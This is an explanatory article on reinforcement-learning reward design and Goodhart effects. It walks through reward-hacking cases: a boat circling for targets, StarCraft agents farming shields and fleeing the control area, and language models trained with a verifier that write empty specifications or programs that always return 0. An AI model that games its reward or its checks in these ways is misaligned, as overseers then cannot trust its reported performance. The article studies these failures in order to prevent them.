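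[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so they cancel. After n steps, the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make that term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero.

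That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The agent doesn't control that, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) extended this result in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They showed that in a never-ending task, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all possible behaviours, provided they start from the same state or the same mix of starting states.

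Participant 25's four numbers would have worked as potentials. Suppose the designer uses the exact reward for the task and adds shaping based on those numbers, with γ = 1. A hungry, thirsty agent that drinks gets a shaping reward of 0.3 − (−1.0) = 1.3. Drinking again adds 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and becoming thirsty again loses the 1.3, so drinking endlessly earns no more shaping reward than drinking once. Judging how good each state is can be useful, but the designer should reward the agent for moving to a better state, not for every step it spends there.

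The ideal potential Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from state s. With this potential, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before training, but a designer can often make a rough guess. For a robot crossing a grid, Klassen describes a potential based on the distance to the goal, adjusted for moves that go wrong.

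However, the theorem only guarantees that shaping won't make a reward worse. Shaping can't correct a reward that was already wrong. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a reward that counted the squares that didn't look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping for getting closer to the dirt, or to the bin when carrying some. The robot scored 23 out of a possible 24, but it covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin. This was one agent in one layout, but the theorem offers no protection in such cases, because covering dirt scored just as well as cleaning it before Osei added shaping.

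### Rewards compared with lists of goals

People without training in AI might find it easier to list what should be true at the end of a task than to write a reward. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with three small tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger while keeping its battery charged. Participants watched a video of the behaviour and then tried to specify it both ways. A reward was a table of scores for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

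Two follow-up studies changed the writing task, and a separate group read finished goal lists and rewards and predicted what the robot would do:

| Study | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with clearer videos | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with scores for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

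In the main study, people wrote correct rewards more than twice as often as correct goal lists. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, someone might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot later puts it down, so no plan could satisfy the whole list. A reward for picking up the suitcase doesn't create this contradiction.

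With the clearer videos, which showed when a fact stopped being true, participants got 11 of 15 goal lists and 10 of 15 rewards right. The large gap in the main study therefore seems to come mostly from people misunderstanding what belongs in a goal list. The other follow-up used only the suitcase task and removed actions from the reward table, so participants could score only facts. Both methods were then equally accurate.

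Participants still found rewards harder to write than goals. In the main study, they rated the mental demand of writing at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and rewards took them 81 percent longer on average. About 87 percent said goals were easier to specify. For reading, there was no clear difference in mental demand or time. Predicting was also fairly easy, since participants only had to pick one of three videos and could guess correctly a third of the time.

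Rani and colleagues defined a correct reward leniently. They counted a reward as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of the best behaviours under it, even if others were equally good. A reward of zero for everything is therefore correct, because every behaviour ties for best. A goal list, by contrast, counted as wrong if it left out a necessary fact. In the main study, 9 percent of the rewards were correct but allowed other behaviours too. Counting these as wrong would lower the share of correct rewards from 47 to 38 percent, still well above the 18 percent for goals.

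These results are compatible with those from the hungry and thirsty agent. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. The robots also couldn't get stuck in loops, whereas participant 25's reward failed because the agent could drink forever. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They are decent evidence that people can say which events in a short task deserve points, but they don't show that people can predict the effect of those points over hundreds of steps.

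### Checking a reward before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined the rewards in 10 of them in detail, often by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for overtaking, and penalised them for changing lanes. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the papers that used shaping, Knox and colleagues examined eight in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

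Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function. Failing one of the first five means that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning sign:

| Check | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a method, without a guarantee like the one for potentials? |
| Order of preference | Does a clearly worse outcome ever score higher than a better one? |
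| Risk | How likely can a disaster be before doing nothing scores higher? |
| Loopholes | Do trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns reward? |
| Missing parts | Does something important, such as passenger comfort, have no effect on the score? |
| Double counting | Do two parts of the reward measure the same thing? |
| Trial and error | Did anyone change the reward to suit the algorithm, not to describe the task better? |
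| Incomplete description | Has anyone left out the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions for ending? |

Knox and colleagues checked whether published reward functions for driving rank outcomes as people would. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and in seven of them the car that crashed scored higher.

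Knox's later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how this can happen with a published reward that gives a car 1 point per step for travelling at 80 km/h and takes away 10 for a collision. A car that drives at that speed for eleven steps and then crashes still scores higher than a parked car, which earns 0. Like participant 25, the designers chose numbers that look right for a single step but favour the wrong behaviour when added up over many steps.

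The check for risk is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Five successful trips then make up for one crash, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Someone who wouldn't ride in a car with a 10 percent chance of crashing should reject this reward, because the average score for such a trip is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The crash penalty would have to be larger than 90 for that average to fall below zero.

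None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious of them, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues describe their estimate of the drunk teenagers' crash rate as rough, but the gap is too large for a small error to matter. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

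Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. A car that is just starting to learn crashes a lot, and a large penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size during training. Either way, the final reward would still reflect how bad a crash is.

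They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and think this may be because trial and error had removed them. That counts in favour of trial and error. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will fix the problem, but it is harder to tell by watching that a car crashes slightly too often.

Knox also advises choosing rewards whose total is easy to describe. If an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, the total is minus the time taken, so the agent maximises it by arriving as soon as possible. If the agent gets +1 for each step towards the goal, the total is the number of such steps, which the agent can increase by never arriving. Describing the total would have exposed the problem with the bicycle's reward before training.

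Muslimani and colleagues turn the check on preferences into a score. A person who knows the task compares pairs of outcomes, the designer calculates which outcome in each pair has the higher return, and Kendall's tau measures how well the two sets of answers agree. When there are no ties, the formula is

(agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

The earlier example had options with rewards of 10, 0 and −50. Adding the trip with a 10 percent chance of a crash, which has an expected reward of 4, makes four options and six pairs. If the person prefers staying parked to the risky trip but otherwise agrees with the reward, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If all the options start from the same state, potential-based shaping doesn't change their order, so the score stays the same.

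In a test that again used the hungry and thirsty agent, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions. When they saw the alignment score, their success rate at picking rewards that led to good policies rose by 41 percent, and 82 percent of them preferred having it. The study was small, and choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. The score can also miss a fault if none of the comparisons reveals it. To catch the fault in participant 25's reward, for instance, someone would have to think of comparing endless drinking with a long walk to the food.

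*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses comparisons between outcomes to build the reward. The designer starts from a description of the task in words, works out the basic objectives and finds measurable quantities that capture them. The designer then keeps a small set of these quantities and uses someone's preferences between outcomes to set their weights. People may find it easier to answer questions about outcomes than to guess the weights. But they still have to know which outcome is better, and anything the chosen quantities leave out has no effect on the reward.

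## How does a simple reward come to favour behaviour nobody wanted?

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race speedboats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with this score as the reward.

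OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. That is probably true of human players, who hit the targets on their way to the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

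### Circling or finishing

A version of the race with invented numbers shows how the two plans compare. Suppose circling earns 3 points a step forever. Following the course earns 4 points a step for 50 steps and then 100 for finishing, after which the race is over. The returns are

circling = 3 / (1 − γ)

finishing = 4(1 − γ⁵⁰) / (1 − γ) + 100γ⁵⁰

Splitting each return at step 50 gives:

| Plan | Part of the return | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
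|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | First 50 steps | 158.0 | 73.8 |
| Finishing | Bonus at the end | 60.5 | 7.7 |
| Finishing | Total | 218.5 | 81.5 |
| Circling | First 50 steps | 118.5 | 55.4 |
| Circling | Everything later | 181.5 | 4.6 |
| Circling | Total | 300 | 60 |

With the same reward function, the best plan is to circle forever when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and to finish the race when γ is 0.95. In both cases, the plan that finishes the race is ahead after 50 steps. But circling continues to earn points after that, and with γ = 0.99 those later points are worth three times as much as the finishing bonus. Circling becomes the better plan when γ rises above about 0.983.

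But lowering the discount factor is a poor fix. With γ = 0.95, the finishing bonus supplies less than a tenth of the return, so the boat follows the course mainly because the targets there give more points per step. If those targets gave 2 points per step instead of 4, circling would again have the higher return, 60 against 44.6. The designer could instead keep γ at 0.99 and raise the bonus above 235, or count each target only once, which would remove the loop.

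Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners failure to badly designed reward shaping, because the points for targets don't cancel out when the boat circles. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Someone reading only the scoring rule would therefore have had trouble spotting the problem.

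### A faulty reward or an undertrained agent

In CoastRunners, the unwanted behaviour scored higher than racing. Unwanted behaviour can also come from the training rather than the reward, as with the queen-hunting chess program, and the two faults can look identical to an observer. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching program that lets students edit the rewards in a small grid world.

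The grid has 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and gets 10 for reaching the opposite corner, which takes eight steps. Every step before the last costs 0.1. There are also two pits, each four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the attempt. A pit normally costs the agent 10, but Jueng replaced this penalty with a reward, R. The program uses γ = 0.95, so the two routes have these returns:

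goal = 10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + ... + γ⁶) = 6.38

pit = Rγ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) = 0.857R − 0.285

Going to the pit and walking to the goal are worth the same when R is 7.774. With R = 20, the pit is worth 16.86, so an agent that heads for it has learned the behaviour that the reward favours, and the reward is faulty. With R = 5, the pit is worth 4.00, and walking to the goal is still the best plan. Jueng ran the training ten times with each reward, and all 20 runs produced an agent that went to a pit.

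With R = 5, every attempt during training ended in a pit. The pits are closer than the goal, and falling into one stops further exploration, so the agent didn't learn that the goal was worth more. Jueng admits first mistaking this for reward hacking. More exploration would help when R is 5, but when R is 20 it would only make the agent find the pit more reliably.

The reward of 5 is still partly responsible, because the same algorithm learned to reach the goal with the original penalty for pits. A reward can therefore rank the plans correctly and still make the best one hard to find. Whether it ranks them correctly also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, the threshold for R in this grid would fall to about 3.8, so a reward of 5 would make the pit the best destination.

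Jueng could settle the question because a computer can calculate the best policy for 25 squares. That is impractical for most games, but designers can still score the unwanted behaviour, as with the flipped Lego block, and compare it with an example of what they wanted. A single walk to the goal, worth 6.38, would show that agents earning 4.00 in the pit had more to learn. In CoastRunners, OpenAI could compare the agent with people who played the game properly, and the people scored lower.

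### Shields in StarCraft

Sometimes an agent learns the intended behaviour and then abandons it. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning. Researchers can instead choose a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but most of the battles are too hard to learn that way.

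Some enemy units have shields that recover slowly. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when agents had the chance to kill such an enemy, they learned to let its shields recover and then damage them again. If killing the last enemy and winning brought 200 points, and breaking a recovered shield brought 50, an agent would earn more points by breaking recovered shields five times than by winning.

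*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same exploit with a different learning algorithm, and plots both the reward and the win rate. In one battle, three units that shoot from a distance face five that fight at close range. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

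This result probably arose because damage was a good guide to winning only while the agents were bad at fighting. Once they could keep an enemy alive without much danger to themselves, they could collect damage points indefinitely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Too little training can't explain the result, because the agents already knew how to win.

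### Staying upstairs in NetHack

To win NetHack, the dungeon game from the hallucination case, a player has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. A 2021 competition ranked entries by number of wins, then by median in-game score. No entry came close to winning, so the score decided the ranking. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that many teams gave up progress deeper into the dungeon to pursue the score.

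Some entries kept their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably contributed to the large number of characters that starved, since a player who doesn't explore soon runs out of food. Among weak players, a character that stays near the surface and survives can outscore one that goes deeper and dies. The score is still a reasonable measure across the whole range of play. The winning entry had a median of 5,300, while people who complete the game average almost 7 million.

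Dharna and colleagues describe these entries as agents that learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there. This is misleading for some of them. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional. The best entry with a neural network stayed near the surface, but it used the network only for fighting and followed hand-written rules for exploring, so its programmers probably chose to keep it there. The competition is therefore good evidence that the score was flawed, but weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning responds to such a flaw.

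Agents trained on the NetHack score don't always stay on the dungeon's upper levels. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents playing as a monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, and one reached level 11. The paper also raises doubts about whether the score is enough to train an agent to finish the game. Researchers still use it because wins are too rare to learn from. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains on changes in the score but also reports a separate measure of progress, so that readers can see when score gains don't match progress.

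### When the environment allows another route

In all of these cases, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues distinguish these failures from ones where the reward describes the right outcome but the environment lets the agent reach it in a way the designers didn't intend. Designers usually need to change the reward to fix the first kind of failure and the environment to fix the second.

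The StarCraft benchmark had both problems. In early experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning system controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over and fought the battle. Because the reward was going up, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues thought the agents were learning to fight. They wanted the agents to win by fighting, but the reward was only for winning. They changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

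They could also have kept the boundary and penalised agents for crossing it. Dharna and colleagues point out that they would then have filed the case under faulty rewards. So the label partly reflects which repair was more convenient. Four more cases from their collection show how often the reward and the environment share the blame:

| System | What earned reward | What it did | What made this possible |
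|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon player | Seeing a screen unlike earlier ones | Stayed near animated water and flowers | The threshold for a "new" screen was too low |
| Hide-and-seek team | Staying out of sight | Picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever | The playing area had no edge |
| Minecraft player | Having a crafted item in the inventory | Made items appear without crafting them | A glitch displayed the item, and the reward counted it |
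| Evolved circuit | A steady signal at 25 kHz | Picked up radio waves from nearby computers | The test lasted two milliseconds, in a room full of computers |

In the hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers put walls around the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents later found other ways to exploit the simulated physics, such as riding on a box to get over the other team's defences.

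The circuit came from an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the designs that score best. The researchers had left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a signal, to see what the search would produce without them. Nobody had thought of the laboratory's computers as part of the environment, but a physical circuit could respond to them.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that false assumptions like the one behind the robot that slid along the ground can also affect real systems. For instance, a designer might assume that a traffic system's software has no security holes. They also discuss the assumption that an agent can't affect its own task specification. A navigation system rewarded for satisfying its users could give useful directions, but it could also nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. If this changes what users want, the system earns more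 reward without giving better directions.

### Proofs of empty specifications

The same problem can arise with computer programs, even though a machine can check them with mathematical certainty. In formal verification, somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a tool called a verifier checks a proof that the program meets it on every permitted input. Several projects use the verifier for Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, to grade the output of language models. The verifier checks only whether the program meets the specification, so a program can pass easily if the specification requires very little.

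*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification "ensures true" places no condition on the result, so any program meets it. A better specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but still allows 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. An accurate specification also requires the result to be in the list.

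In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing programs. When they rewarded the models for specifications that compiled and passed the verifier, the pass rate rose substantially, but the proportion at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The models had learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove. Adding a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference stopped this decline and slightly lowered the pass rate.

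Huang and colleagues guard against the same exploit by giving empty specifications a reward of zero. Otherwise, their reward gives 0.05 for producing usable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it passes the verifier and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong answers, such as 100 in the example. Without the zero rule, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the verifier would earn 0.20.

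Rewarding specifications for ruling out wrong answers is not enough either. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for passing the verifier, a small model's specifications ruled out 29 percent of the wrong answers on average, up from 22 percent, but fewer of the specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning began. This makes sense because a specification can easily rule out wrong answers if it can rule out right ones too.

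*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write programs that meet existing specifications. The average reward on problems outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581. One of these problems was about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called that function. Tan gave no reward to programs that altered the specification, but these two programs left it unchanged.

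Tan found the loopholes by examining only five problems, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the loopholes. He then removed poorly specified tasks and trained again, and the reward peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The difference between the two runs doesn't measure the effect of the loopholes, because the second run also used tasks from more sources and left out the easiest ones.

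The two projects had different faults. Yan and colleagues' first reward had no term for the strength of a specification, so they added one. Tan's verifier correctly checked the specifications it received, but some of them were bad, so he changed the tasks. He concludes that choosing the training tasks is part of designing the reward.

### Counting the cases

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of unintended behaviour from existing lists and researchers' submissions. Dharna and colleagues give longer accounts of 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved, and mostly leave out tests that researchers staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

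One well-documented case is enough to show that a high reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The collections also show that this happens with very different methods. Dharna and colleagues cover reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, but they also describe an image-processing network that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the photographs from the maps. It hid the missing details in each map as a pattern too faint for people to see. Designers can also learn from these cases what to look for, such as rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly.

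The collections can't show how often rewards fail, because people don't send in reports of systems that simply did what was intended. A list of sixty cases would look the same whether they came from 600 projects or 60,000. Dharna and colleagues do include successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, but they chose those for being surprising too. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, which may be true, but 26 cases picked for their interest can't establish it. A growing list wouldn't show that the problem is getting worse either, since more people now train such systems and know to report what they find.

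Estimating how often loopholes occur requires counting the projects without them too. In the small survey by Booth and colleagues, 7 of 24 practitioners reported a loophole. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also gives a rough count. It tested its algorithm on all 14 StarCraft battles and reports the shield exploit in one, though another algorithm or a longer training run might have found it in more.

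## When does optimising an imperfect reward make the true outcome worse?

Goodhart's law, which the shield-breaking StarCraft agents illustrated, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1970s paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks are normally a fair guide to what students know, but a student who badly needs high marks may cheat and get them without learning more.

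Goodhart's law is only a tendency. It doesn't tell a designer which measures will fail, how soon, or how much damage will follow.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make part of the question exact. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If J is the expected return, this means that there are two policies π and π′ with

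J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy can be hackable even if it puts every outcome in the right order:

| Result | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of A or C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns rank A above B and B above C. But if a system that always produced B switched to choosing A or C with equal probability, its average proxy return would rise from 1 to 1.5 and its average true return would fall from 2 to 1.5.

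A more accurate proxy value for B doesn't remove the problem unless it is exactly 2. If the proxy value were 1.9, a 65 percent chance of A and a 35 percent chance of C would score 1.95 on both scales, which is above B on the proxy and below it on the true objective. Whenever the two values of B differ, some gamble between A and C scores between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one is trivial, giving every policy the same return. A trivial reward is safe but useless for training. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

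The reason is that returns are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s,a) is the number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. Each reward function therefore has one direction of change in these counts that raises its return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, there is always another direction that raises one return and lowers the other. A stochastic policy can take a small step in that direction by slightly adjusting its probabilities.

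When the list of policies is finite, they can't be adjusted slightly, and some simplified proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe because it never scores one room above two, but one that counts only the attic is unsafe because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective.

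The theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful change. In the three-outcome example, A is best under both the proxy and the true objective, so an algorithm that finds the best policy for the proxy also finds the best one for the true objective. The theorem also doesn't show that the harm is large. With B at 1.9, no change that raises the proxy return can reduce true value by as much as 0.1. Skalse and colleagues say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict.

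*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy. A designer can at least test for this if there is some way to measure the true outcome.

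### Leaving out something people value

Proxies often leave out things that are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them all can exist at once. The proxy covers only some of the attributes.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

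Suppose the system starts with a random ranking that gives 1 for each attribute in the proxy and 7 for each of the others:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Near the start, a small loss of diversity allows a gain in revenue about seven times as large, so the true value rises. By the third row, the proxy value is still rising, but each small gain now requires a loss of diversity seven times as large.

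Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The resulting harm can be small. In this example, the true value falls only from 16 to 14.14, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. In their model, unlimited harm requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or rising costs. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring the true value below whatever level we choose. The true value then ends up below that level, whichever optimisation method is used.

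Leaving diversity out of the proxy does harm only because revenue uses up some of the limited attention that diversity also needs.

One remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to improve anything, so the site would stay at 16 instead of reaching 20. The system would also have to identify the omitted attributes, which is difficult when there are many and nobody has listed them.

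The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes where a bit more of the shared resource would do the most good. They would begin with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But people would also have to notice when well-being became the bigger concern, and the designers left it out of the original proxy because they couldn't measure it.

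### Why the true return can rise and then fall

The same pattern can appear when the proxy omits nothing but has the wrong weights. Suppose a robot divides an hour between mopping, tidying and standing idle. Its reward is 3 points per minute of mopping and 1 per minute of tidying, but its owner values a minute of mopping at 1 and a minute of tidying at 2.

| Stage | Mopping | Tidying | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
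|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 80 | 60 |
| Idle time runs out | 45 min | 15 min | 0 min | 150 | 75 |
| End | 60 min | 0 min | 0 min | 180 | 60 |

At first, training mostly replaces idle time with mopping, which helps the owner too. Once there is no idle time left, the only way to raise the reward is to replace tidying with mopping. Each minute replaced adds 2 to the proxy return and subtracts 1 from the true return.

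Karwowski and colleagues show how Goodhart's law arises in reinforcement learning generally. Training pushes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a limit, such as an action whose probability has already reached zero. The policy then has to move along that limit instead, which may lower the true return.

Researchers used small artificial environments to measure how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They made each proxy by blending a random true reward with a second random reward, then increased the strength of optimisation in steps. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,400 cases, and did so less often when the proxy was close to the true reward. People don't write rewards by drawing random numbers, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real projects run into trouble.

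The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The distance between two reward functions is the angle θ between their directions. If the designer knows an upper bound on θ, training is safe until

gain in proxy return per unit of policy change < sin θ × the largest possible gain

To see why, let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the direction in which the policy is moving. The gain in proxy return is then cos φ times the largest possible gain. The angle between the true objective's direction and the policy's can be as large as φ + θ, so the true return can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ.

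For the mopping robot, the gain drops to about 65 percent of its maximum when idle time runs out, so the rule stops training there if the designer allows for an angle above 41 degrees. A designer who allowed for the actual angle of 71 degrees would keep the true return of 75, while one who assumed the angle was at most 30 degrees would let the return fall to 60. Both returns are well below the 120 that an hour of tidying is worth.

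In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, this rule prevented every fall in the true objective, but it also gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any true objective within the allowed angle might start to fall, even though most of the others would still be improving. Early stopping therefore suits tasks where a fall would do serious harm and where somebody has a good idea of how wrong the proxy could be.

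Stopping at the first drop in the true outcome isn't entirely reliable either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies using a learned score to pick the best of many answers. It reports cases where true quality dipped or levelled off, then recovered as the number of answers increased.

### Do more capable agents make it worse?

If stronger optimisation can push a policy past the point where the true outcome is best, a more capable agent might do more harm with the same reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic tests of this. The tests used nine faulty proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood sugar in diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a concept in the wrong way or in too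 small an area.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed, not journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises illness too little | No | – |
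| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk, not cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The experiments varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. More capable agents tended to get more proxy reward and less true reward.

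In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars among many human drivers. Small networks let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never join. If one car stops and this lets the other 19 speed up from 20 to 25 metres per second, the average speed of all 20 rises from 20 to 23.75, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. Someone who tested only small networks would have had no warning of this.

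Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have helped little, because in most of the tasks the two stayed positively correlated even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference between them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

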